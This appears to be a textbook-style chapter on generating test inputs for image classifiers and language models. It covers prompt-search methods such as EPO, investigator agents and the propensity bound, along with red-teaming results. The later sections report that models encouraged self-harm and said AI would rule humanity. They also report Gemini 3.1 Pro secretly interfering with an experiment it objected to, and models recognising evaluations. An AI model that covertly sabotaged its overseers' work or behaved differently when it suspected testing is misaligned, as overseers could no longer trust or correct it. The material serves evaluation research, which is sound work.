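These rules don't guarantee that an engineer would build the road. Riccio and Tonella checked the roads on which the car failed against American highway guidelines, which require a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. A well-trained driving network failed on 142 roads, and only one of them met the guideline, by less than five inches. A poorly trained network failed on 229 roads, and 56 of them met it. The guideline therefore helps separate a network that fails almost only on extreme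 bends from one that also fails on ordinary ones. But it is meant for designing roads, and an old mountain road may break it.

Riccio and Tonella ran a similar comparison on digits, with human assessors. The assessors recognised the original digit in 82 of 90 images that a poor classifier got wrong, and in 69 of 90 that a good one got wrong. They also rated their confidence from −2 to 2, where 0 meant "borderline" and 1 "quite confident". For the digits they recognised, their average confidence was 1.52 with the poor classifier and 0.46 with the good one. Many digits that count as valid because someone chose the right label may therefore fail the definition's confidence requirement. The later study did not include a confidence rating in its definition of a valid answer.

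Designers can apply the same idea to tables of data. A generator of loan applications might require that nobody has worked for more years than they have lived and that the monthly payments add up to the total, which a program can check instantly. Scenario languages for driving simulators also impose syntax rules. A scenario that breaks them cannot run, though one that follows them may still describe absurd traffic. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that vision-language models, which take both images and text, have produced scenarios with syntax errors.

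The description also limits what the search can reach. DeepJanus's roads are all flat, with two lanes of fixed width, clear markings, green grass on both sides and good weather. Moving the control points cannot produce snow, a faded line or a pedestrian. Nor can the search add a coffee stain to a digit, and because it only moves existing points, it is unlikely to add a crossbar to a 7. A poor description can also make the images worse. DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white, as if they were handwritten digits, and people judged only 61% of them valid. Riccio and Tonella found no workable description for ImageNet photographs.

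### Asking people only about doubtful cases

When no such description exists, testers can instead reduce how much checking people have to do. Ghobari and colleagues built HiL-TV, a validator that learns from human answers during use. It compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, such as average squared pixel difference, texture similarity and VAE reconstruction error. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns from a first batch of labelled pairs which combinations of values indicate a valid alteration.

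HiL-TV then accepts the classifier's label for every pair on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. It draws a random batch from the remaining pairs for a person to label, retrains the classifier on all labels so far, and repeats until no pairs are left. The retraining data include the labels accepted from the classifier, so its confident mistakes are used for training without anyone having checked them.

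Ghobari and colleagues tested HiL-TV on 6,493 of SmartInside AI's altered pictures, 54% of which were valid, and on 1,574 pictures from the public set, 81% of which were valid.

| Data set | Share labelled by people | Overall accuracy | Errors among automatic verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 96% | 5.0% |
| Power equipment | 43.0% | 99% | 1.8% |
| Cars and other things | 48.8% | 96% | 7.8% |
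| Cars and other things | 82.1% | 99% | 5.6% |

The overall accuracy in the last column follows from the other two columns, because it counts every human label as correct. Accuracy on the public set is 99% mostly because people labelled four fifths of the pictures. The result for power equipment is more impressive. With equal amounts of human labelling, HiL-TV was also at least 12.9% more accurate on average than two older validators that each use a single measure.

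Real use will probably be harder, because the researchers simulated the person in the loop by looking up the known label. For the power equipment, they had also already removed the pictures on which their two labellers disagreed, which are the ones where a classifier would most need help and a single person's answer is least reliable.

### Vision-language models as judges

Some developers now replace the human judge with a vision-language model. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), a system for generating driving videos, uses one called Qwen2.5-VL to discard clips in which objects vanish or change shape. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses two such models to judge whether a human driver could plausibly encounter the exact scene in an image. Both prompts concern realism, so a scene can pass even if its original label is no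 longer correct, for instance because a lane marking has moved.

The wording of the prompt affects the answer. *Pristine Models* (2026), which checks whether image generators reproduce certain restricted concepts, reports that a judge asked a separate yes-or-no question about each category tended to confirm the category named. The paper now uses a prompt that lists all the categories at once and requires positive evidence for each one selected. For a generated digit, "which digit is this, if any?" is therefore a safer prompt than "is this still a 5?". People may well be influenced in the same way, and the ImageNet survey in Riccio and Tonella's study named both pizza and the classifier's answer.

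An automated judge can agree closely with people when it has a reference answer. In *BabyVision* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, image generators solve puzzles by drawing on a picture. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with human assessors on 269 of 280 drawings, but it was given a human solution for each one. A newly generated test image has no such reference. The seed image could serve as one, though showing the judge a clear 5 might also make it more likely to see a 5 in the altered image.

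Validators that work without a reference call for more caution. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) found that three vision-language models gave hallucinated responses to most of the images in its test, and recommends assessing such models before use. Assessing a validator means comparing its verdicts with human ones on a sample of generated images, including images that people reject. The agreement rate alone is not enough, because a validator could reach the 88% agreement mentioned earlier by accepting every image.

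### Inputs that nobody can label

Requiring a confident human label excludes some inputs that a deployed system will receive. Ghobari and colleagues classify a picture of a white-out snowstorm as invalid because even experts could not find a defect in the equipment it shows. But SmartInside AI made the snowy pictures to prepare its system for Canada, where cameras will sometimes photograph white-outs. Riccio and Tonella regard pixel corruption as more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, since it rarely occurs unless a camera malfunctions. Cameras do malfunction, though, and removing every damaged image leaves the system's behavior on such images untested.

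The definition is still right for counting misclassifications, because if neither people nor any other record can identify what an image shows, there is no correct label for the classifier to miss. Such an image can still be useful for testing. A driving system that receives a frozen or blank camera frame should slow down or alert the driver, and a tester can check that it does so without labelling the frame. ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, gives another reason to test with such images. According to Riccio and Tonella, it requires developers to identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible, and a situation can be plausible even if people cannot recognise what the camera shows.

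It seems best to keep two collections of tests. One contains valid inputs and checks for the right label, while the other contains plausible inputs without a usable label and checks for a safe response. An open-ended search is a poor source for the second collection, because it will mostly find static that no sensor produces. Engineers can instead simulate known faults, such as dead rows of pixels or ice on the lens, and take the frequency of each fault from maintenance records.

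The correct label for an image is sometimes known even when people cannot see it in the image. If a photograph shows a cracked insulator, the label is still "cracked" after snow is added, and a simulator records where it placed a pedestrian in fog. These cases can show whether a network detects something that people miss. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the snow or fog may have removed the information the network needed.

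## Searching for prompts that bring out unusual behaviour in language models

To test a language model, a tester describes a behaviour, such as stating a falsehood or encouraging self-harm, and searches for prompts that bring it out. The tester usually can't compare the model's answers with a fixed set of labels, because the model answers in free text.

Text is harder to search than images because it is discrete. A search can make a pixel slightly lighter, but it can only change a prompt by whole tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models read. With a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^56 possible twelve-token prompts.

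It is also harder to tell which prompts lie outside the training distribution, because developers train language models on vast amounts of text and mostly don't publish it. Such prompts often use ordinary sentences to describe a situation that almost never occurs in text, such as a company putting a model in charge of its email when the inbox contains a plan to replace that model.

The details of a situation affect what models do. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 such details across 11 test environments and measured how readily 23 language models did things they were not supposed to do. Six of the details were strategic and six were not. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well, so a tester who varied only the strategic details would have missed much of the effect.

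### Perplexity

A language model gives every token a probability p based on the tokens before it. The average of −ln p over a text's tokens is the cross-entropy, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Fluent text has low perplexity because each token is fairly easy to predict.

Suppose a model treats each word of "the cook boiled eggs" as one token and gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Their product is 1/100,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 100,000, or about 18. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words. Replacing "eggs" with "violins", which has a probability of 0.00001, raises the perplexity to about 211.

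Perplexity is an average, so one strange word matters less in a longer text. The same swap in a 40-word sentence would raise the perplexity by only 28%. Perplexity is also a form of likelihood, so it has the same general failures. For example, a prompt that repeats one word hundreds of times can have a very low perplexity, since each repetition is easy to predict.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

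Like activation maximisation on images, a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron needs a prior, because otherwise it ends in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use cross-entropy for this. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the neuron's activation on prompt t, C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, and λ sets how much fluency counts. A high λ keeps the prompt close to ordinary text, much as a low temperature kept the molecular search close to low energies.

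EPO works on eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. Each round has three steps:

1. Backpropagation estimates how much the objective would change if any given token in the vocabulary replaced the one at any given position. EPO keeps the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
2. EPO makes 32 copies of each prompt and swaps one token in each copy for one of the promising ones.
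3. It runs the model on all 256 new prompts and keeps the best one for each λ.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The method repeats the round 300 times. Every 30 rounds it keeps only one of the prompts, which helps it escape dead ends.

The surviving prompts range from fluent ones with lower activations to less fluent ones with higher activations. One prompt found for a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model from 2023, had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. Another had an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. With λ = 0.1, the second prompt scores higher, 9.34 against 6.99. With λ = 1, the first scores higher, 3.86 against 2.00. Their scores are equal at a λ of about 0.6. Keeping both prompts lets the researcher decide afterwards how strange a prompt to accept.

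That neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times with 12-token prompts and compared the results with the 64 extracts that activated it most in 500 million tokens of the Pile, the public text collection that Pythia was trained on. Ordinary 12-token extracts from the Pile have an average perplexity of about 40, and a perplexity of about 365 is two standard deviations above the mean on the log scale.

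| Notable part of the prompt | Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example", after an ordinary phrase | 32 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 45 | 6.71 |
| "For exampl," | 944 | 8.06 |
| "example f.ie." | 3,041 | 7.43 |
| "(so for example", after jumbled words | 2,165 | 10.13 |

The dataset examples alone would have shown that the neuron responds to "for example" and "i.e.". EPO also found that it responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to strings of several such phrases that hardly anyone would write. Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases and that its activation grows when more than one is present. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to ordinary text, EPO's prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than any the dataset search found.

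EPO has less of an advantage when the prompt has to be fluent. In another experiment, the researchers chose random directions in the model's internal activations and looked for prompts that moved the activations along them. With cross-entropy limited to 6, scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better than EPO. EPO's results also depend heavily on the random start. The highest activation in a run on the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so we can't conclude much about a neuron from a single run that reaches only a low activation.

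The search can also get stuck because it swaps one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone leaves nonsense, even if replacing both would give a better word. Later versions of EPO use other language models to fix this. According to *ADAPT* (2026), the ContextBench benchmark introduced two of them. One periodically uses a large language model to generate variations on the current prompts. The other keeps the tokens that activate the neuron most and uses a second model to rewrite the text around them. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) uses EPO to find fluent prompts that steer a model away from a given persona.

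### Training a model to write the prompts

EPO needs a new search for every target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train a language model, the investigator, to write a prompt for whatever target it receives, so most of the computation happens during training.

It is easy to get a model's response to a given prompt but hard to find a prompt that produces a given response. Li and colleagues therefore run the model under test on many ordinary prompts and fine-tune the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. In their first experiment, they trained it on a million extracts of web text. The prompts it produced were on the right topic but often didn't make the target response very likely.

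A reinforcement learning step improves the investigator, the model that writes the prompts. It writes several prompts x for a target response y, and the model under test gives p(y|x), the probability of the target after each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the investigator to favour the prompt in each pair that makes the target more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

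DPO tends to make the investigator repetitive. To get the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic", it learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the phrase. This works but reveals almost nothing about the model under test. The full objective therefore has three terms:

average of ln p(y|x) + β₁ × (entropy of the prompts) − β₂ × (cross-entropy of the prompts).

The entropy term rewards variety, and the last term rewards fluent prompts, as measured by their probability under the model being tested. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the ideal investigator samples prompts in proportion to p(x)p(y|x), the same product that defines a typical image of a class.

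Li and colleagues approach this objective in rounds, using the Frank–Wolfe method. Each round trains a new investigator with the reward

ln p(y|x) − λ ln p_old(x|y),

where p_old is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. With λ = 0.5, a prompt that they would write with probability e^−10 gains 5, and one with probability e^−30 gains 15. Repetition, now familiar, loses most of its appeal. A later round found that the start of a quotation attributed to J. K. Rowling would lead the model to the phrase about magic.

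On 4,096 target texts, the average prompt from the combined investigators gave the target a log-probability of −1.150, compared with −0.922 for DPO alone. But their best prompt out of several scored −0.528, compared with −0.621 for DPO. Variety lowered the average score but raised the best one, which is worthwhile for a tester who can run many prompts.

### Hallucinations and aberrant behaviour

Testers rarely need a model to produce one exact sentence. To study hallucinations, Li and colleagues took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They then looked for prompts that would lead Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, to support each answer. One investigator model wrote a response that would support the misconception, and another wrote a prompt likely to produce that response. Training a single investigator directly on the judge's score worked much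 worse in early experiments.

With 25 prompts per misconception, at least one prompt succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions. Combining three rounds, or 75 prompts per misconception, raised this to 93%. A similar search succeeded for 81% of 3,804 symptom descriptions from a psychiatric manual, such as intrusive thoughts followed by repetitive actions.

These rates can be high even when a single prompt is unlikely to succeed. If each prompt had an independent 7.3% chance of success, at least one of 25 prompts would succeed 85% of the time. The reverse model alone, without reinforcement learning, reached 82% for hallucinations and 76% for the symptoms, so the later training added only a few percentage points.

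Some of the successes may also not be real errors. One target was the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten and feeling the change begin, and Llama continued in the same style, describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva that rewrites DNA. A reader could reasonably take this for fiction. Another prompt asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke bulls, and the response said that the colour of the cape helps to stimulate the charge, which is a false answer to a sincere question. This problem resembles label preservation in images, because a prompt can change what counts as a good answer.

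### The propensity bound

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If a behaviour occurs once in a million responses, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing it, and nearly every prompt gets a reward of zero. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, introduced the propensity bound (PRBO) in 2025 to address this problem.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model under test gives response y to prompt x, and let S(x, y) be a judge's score. For example, S might be 0 if the response shows the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. The search tries to raise

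ln E_p[exp(λS(x, y))],

where E_p is the average over the model's own responses. With λ = 20, responses without the behaviour contribute only e^−20, about 2 × 10^−9, so the average is almost exactly the probability of the behaviour unless that is extremely small.

Now take a second model, the proposal model, that shows the behaviour much more readily and gives response y with probability q(y|x). Weighting each of its responses by p/q turns an average over its responses into an average over the original model's, as long as the proposal model can produce them all:

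ln E_p[exp(λS)] = ln E_q[(p/q) × exp(λS)].

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

ln E_p[exp(λS)] ≥ E_q[λS(x, y) + ln p(y|x) − ln q(y|x)].

The right-hand side is the bound. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) computes the expression in brackets for one response from the proposal model and uses it as a training reward.

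This reward changes smoothly even when nobody has seen the model under test show the behaviour. Suppose the proposal model writes a response that shows it, with probability q = 10^−20, and the model under test would give the same response with probability p = 10^−30. With S = 0, the reward is ln(p/q) = ln(10^−10), or about −23.0. A different prompt that raises p to 10^−28, with q unchanged, raises the reward to about −18.4. Under either prompt, the response is far too unlikely to turn up in samples from the model under test, but the better prompt still gets a higher reward.

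The bound can be very loose. If the proposal model always shows the behaviour, the gap between the bound and the true log-probability equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the proposal model's responses to the responses the original model gives when it shows the behaviour. A search can therefore raise the reward by finding prompts on which the two models' wording is more similar, without making the behaviour more common.

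Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found in *PosteriorBench* that good proposal models are hard to build. They drew a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and collected those that contained, for instance, a profane word or a Chinese character. This gave them true examples of behaviours with probabilities down to 1 in 100,000. They then compared ways of building a proposal model, a second model meant to produce such responses often and in the right proportions.

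None of the methods achieved a low divergence with few runs. In one comparison, choosing among instructions written by a language model took 19,000 runs and left a divergence of 25.2, enough to put the bound about 90 billion times below the true probability. Fine-tuning on true examples reduced the divergence to 4.3, which corresponds to a bound about 74 times too low, but took 3.7 million runs. Most of those runs go into finding the rare examples, which is the work a proposal model should avoid. The propensity bound is therefore more useful for guiding a search than for estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs.

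### What the searches found

3Blue1Brown's profile of the laboratory, *Transluce*, reports that investigators trained with the bound found previously unknown behaviours in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Some of the models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on this work, Schwettmann describes a Qwen model recommending self-injury to a depressed and anxious user who asks what to do.

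In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) published over 1,300 patterns of prompts that bring out unexpected behaviour in six recent open-weight models. They searched in two ways, by evolving prompts with access to the model's internals and by generating and testing prompts in bulk. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, and a model called Inkling answered a question about cleaning grout and then made a sexual advance. Some of the behaviours occurred in about 1% of responses to their prompt and others nearly every time.

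The searches also found flaws in the judge. Chowdhury and colleagues gave it a rubric of yes-or-no questions for each behaviour, and the first rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as an example of the behaviour. People then labelled transcripts from the search, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched their labels. It makes sense to use search results for this rather than ordinary transcripts, because the search concentrates on the cases the judge gets wrong. But each revision fixes only the flaws the search has found so far.

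### Searching over categories of query

Users may never send the prompts that these searches find, even the fluent ones. Rahn, Qi and colleagues, working in an Anthropic research programme, therefore search for categories of query instead of individual prompts in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026). A category is a short description that many different queries fit, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles".

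To score a category, the method uses one language model to write a range of queries that fit it, and the model under test answers them. A reward model then rates how badly each answer violates a given principle, such as that the assistant should not be sexist. A filter model checks whether each query is an open request for the bad behaviour, since a sexist answer to a request for sexist jokes would be unsurprising. The category's score combines the results for all its queries, so a single outlier can't raise it much.

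Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the model that proposes categories but doesn't directly optimise the queries to cause violations, so the queries stay varied and natural. Query-category iteration keeps a pool of the worst-scoring queries and asks a strong language model what they have in common. It then tests the resulting category, looser versions of it, and random categories, and adds the worst new queries to the pool. This method usually found bad categories faster, especially with few queries.

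Both methods beat random sampling of categories in every setting, across seven models and 12 principles. But the comparison used the reward model's score, which the searches were trying to raise, so some of their advantage may come from the reward model's mistakes.

The examples suggest that many of the violations are real. In three of them, the users asked for nothing improper. One model, asked to predict the course of technology, replied that AI would rule humanity. A traveller who asked about the disadvantages of Paris got a warning about "aggressive migrants". A request for funny names for academic courses for women produced sexist ones.

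Combinations of features seem to matter more than single features. Answers about AI ruling humanity were far more likely when the question about technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Rahn and colleagues suspect that developers train models on separate collections of examples, each with its own typical language, format and topic, and that the models learn accidental links between these features. The finding also gives some support to the idea that a generator can produce rare inputs by recombining features, since the models that propose categories and write queries may never have been trained on a user query with a particular combination.

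A category is easier to act on than a single prompt because a developer can compare it with users' queries or write training examples that fit it. But the search will miss failures that depend on exact wording, and it is unlikely to find kinds of query that are absent from the data its generators learned from.

### Why fluent text can be unbelievable

A prompt can have low perplexity and still be implausible. One of EPO's prompts was "OPLE TODAY is the newest hit on TV, streaming online and". Its perplexity of 49 is close to the Pile's average, but a user seems unlikely to send it. Real users paste in error logs, misspell words and change language mid-sentence, all of which can raise perplexity. A filter based on perplexity could easily accept prompts like EPO's and reject ones that users actually send.

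The problem is worse for whole situations. Each sentence in the story about the company's email could come from an ordinary office. The story is suspicious because, within a few messages, the model has unlimited access, learns that it will be replaced and finds a way to prevent this. Perplexity is calculated from how unexpected each word is, so such a coincidence barely affects it.

Testers can instead use another language model to judge realism. The judge rates how likely each scenario is to arise in actual use, perhaps from 1 to 10. A rating is hard to interpret by itself, so the tester should mix in some real conversations for comparison. If these average 8 and the generated ones average 5, the judge has detected a difference. The tester can also show the judge a real conversation next to a generated one and have it pick the real one. If the judge is right only half the time, it is doing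 no better than chance, though a better judge might still detect a difference.

A judge that is good at detecting behaviour may be poor at rating realism. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that generates scenarios for a chosen behaviour and measures how often and how severely it occurs, and they report that its results correlate strongly with their own labels. People can label a behaviour by reading the transcript, but to label realism they also have to know how others use the product. A search that includes the realism rating in its objective will also tend to exploit the judge's errors, as the search for self-harm did with the ice.

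A realistic scenario can still be rare. Schwettmann notes that investigators learn which situations bring out a behaviour but not how likely those situations are. She suggests measuring the behaviour on real user data where available, or building realistic simulations of users.

### When the model recognises the test

The model under test may also reveal that a scenario is unconvincing, since some models write in their reasoning that the situation looks like an evaluation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of recent research that featured the paper "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated", points out that safety tests assume a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. A model that can detect a test could appear safer than it is.

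In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) counted how often models voiced this suspicion. They used Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool in which AI agents test a model in simulated conversations. In one scenario, a model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had objected to an experiment the team was about to run. They ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced the suspicion in 12 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five. The other ten models each did so at most twice.

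Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. The only other case was a single run of Kimi K2.6. Gemini interfered secretly in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion that the scenario was a test and in four of the eight in which it didn't. The two rates would have been equal with one fewer case among the 12, so the runs don't show that Gemini interfered because it took the scenario for a test. For the general claim that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, Lynch and colleagues rely on other studies from 2025 and 2026, including one by OpenAI and Apollo.

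When a model says it suspects it is being tested, that can serve as a quick check on whether the scenario is plausible. The model is better placed to judge this than any outsider, because its behaviour depends on what it takes the situation to be. A scenario that convinces every human reader is still a poor test if the model treats it as an exercise. The check also requires a comparison with real conversations. If the model voices the same suspicion in 10% of those, a rate of 10% in generated scenarios is not evidence that they are less plausible.

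A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model voiced no suspicion, and they acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. They also treat written reasoning with caution, since it may not reflect what produced the answer. If a model voices suspicion in two runs out of 20, it may rarely suspect a test, or it may rarely write the suspicion down.

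Filtering out scenarios in which the model voices suspicion makes this worse. Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 scenarios as tests and mentions this in its output for 30 of them. A tester who discards those 30 keeps 70 scenarios, and the model has recognised 30 of these, or 43%, with no sign of it in the output. A search that penalises voiced suspicion would make the problem worse still, because it would favour scenarios in which the model doesn't mention a test, whether or not it recognises one.

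One way to check whether a model is reacting to being tested is to change the details that make a scenario look staged, such as an overly convenient email or a company with a made-up name, and see whether its behaviour changes. This is more informative than asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, since that question suggests the answer. If the behaviour stays the same across many such versions, it probably depends little on the model recognising a test. If the behaviour disappears once the scenario looks more natural, the original result may have been a response to the test.

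## What a generated failure shows about the model

A language model may misbehave in a scenario because it recognises a test, which is one way in which a generated failure can mislead. Other kinds of model raise similar problems. Suppose a diffusion model draws a cyclist crossing a foggy street, and a driving network shown the picture does not brake. To conclude that the network will make such errors on the road, the tester needs five premises:

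1. The input is plausible.
2. The tester knows the correct output.
3. The model's output is wrong.
4. The error comes from the model and not from a flaw that the generator introduced.
5. The case stands for others that will occur in use.

Any of these premises can be false while the others are true. The bicycle may have three wheels, or the cyclist may be too faint for anyone to tell whether the car should brake. The car may be right to keep going because the cyclist is 80 metres away. The network may have reacted to a texture that the diffusion model leaves in every picture, or such a scene may never occur on a real road. If each premise has an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

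Human judges and automatic checks can test whether an input is plausible and whether the model's output is wrong. They have often found that reported failures included invalid images or images whose correct label had changed. Finding the cause of an error and estimating how often it will recur require other evidence.

### Scaling an input without limit

An error is more informative about a particular network if other networks would not also make it, so it helps to know how networks generally behave on inputs far from their training data.

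Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a theorem about such classifiers. If one multiplies almost any input x by a large enough number α, the network's confidence in some class comes as close to 1 as one likes. The proof has three steps:

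1. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so its class scores are f(x) = Vx + a. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own V and a.
2. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back. As α grows, αx therefore crosses only finitely many boundaries and then stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, and the softmax turns this growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

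For example, if one of two classes leads the other by 0.5α − 3, its probability is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.999 at α = 20. The proof assumes that no two rows of V are identical, because the difference between two classes with identical rows would never grow. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this assumption. "Almost any" excludes the directions in which two classes tie exactly.

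In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each class score is a sum of terms that shrink with the input's distance from the training examples. When an input is far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so every class gets nearly the same probability.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. They then clipped all values to the permitted range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to their maximum, so the typical image is nearly white with dark specks.

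Training can increase the factor needed to produce the effect, but it cannot remove the effect. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about noise, including noise that a search had altered to raise the networks' confidence. The median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10^15 for digits, but some factor was always enough, as the theorem implies.

### Drifting towards a constant answer

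Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a seemingly opposite tendency. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant, often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets a probability of 0.1, which is the least confident prediction possible.

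Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight data sets of images and text, then tested them on data that differed from the training data, such as blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions tended to be to the constant answer.

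Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few combinations of features, and unfamiliar inputs fit these combinations less well. The signal from the input therefore shrinks from layer to layer, until the biases largely determine the output. They also calculated what the biases alone would produce, and the result was close to the constant answer.

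The formula f(x) = Vx + a shows roughly why the two findings are compatible. Scaling an input up makes Vx so large that a no longer matters. Unfamiliar content with ordinary pixel values tends to make Vx small, so mostly a remains. The findings also differ in scope, because the theorem covers each input as it is scaled up indefinitely, while the drift is a tendency in averages over whole data sets, which may include inputs that get high confidence.

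Hein and colleagues' measurements show both patterns. The table gives the average probability of the top class for two networks they trained in the ordinary way.

| Input | Network trained on digits | Network trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same collection | 0.991 | 0.949 |
| Images from another collection | 0.654 (clothes) | 0.800 (house numbers) |
| Smoothed noise | 0.463 | 0.825 |
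| Smoothed noise after a search for high confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Confidence is lower on unfamiliar images, as expected from the drift, but at 0.800 it is still far above 0.1. The search in the last row could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was enough to produce full confidence.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to the drift. When they altered digits with an adversarial perturbation, the signals inside the network grew and its predictions moved away from the constant answer. A network that estimates age from photographs drifted as expected when they blurred the faces, but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

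A search for confident errors looks for these exceptions, so a hard enough search should find nonsense inputs that almost any ReLU classifier labels with confidence. Such inputs are weak evidence about how the network handles unfamiliar inputs that arrive by chance.

A tester can also learn from comparing a wrong answer with the one the network would give if it ignored its input. If 60% of the training images were cats and the network gives a strange picture a 60% probability of being a cat, it may have made almost no use of the picture. If it gives a picture of beads a 99% probability of being a leopard, something in the picture probably produced the answer, and the tester can try to find out what.

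How engineers train a network determines whether the constant answer does harm. Kang and colleagues trained one to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift towards these averages will decline to answer, because 0 is the highest. In tests, their network declined more often as images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never did.

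Most of the networks in both studies are small by current standards, and the only language model that Kang and colleagues tested was DistilBERT. They also acknowledge that they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go. A large vision-language model may therefore not drift in the same way.

### Errors that come from the generator

Generated images can contain slight blur, repeated textures or inconsistent shadows, and a network may react to these instead of the intended content. For example, passing photographs through a VAE lowered a classifier's accuracy even without any search.

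Testers can check whether the generator is causing the failures by having it draw ordinary scenes too. Suppose the driving network misses 30% of generated cyclists in fog and 28% of generated cyclists in clear daylight, but only 2% of real cyclists in clear daylight. Most of the failures then come from the generator, and the fog makes little difference. This comparison can mislead if the generator draws daylight well and fog badly.

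A stronger check is to use the generated failure as a prediction and test it on real images. If the model makes the same error on real images of cyclists in fog, the evidence for the failure no longer depends on how well the generator draws fog.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made predictions of this kind about GoogLeNet, the 2014 image classifier that they call InceptionV1. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one random place in each photograph. They arranged these sets of activations on a plane, with similar ones close together, and averaged them within the cells of a grid. For each average, they used a search similar to activation maximisation to produce an image that evokes those activations. They also estimated which classes each average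 supported. The resulting atlas of small synthetic pictures shows what the layer responds to.

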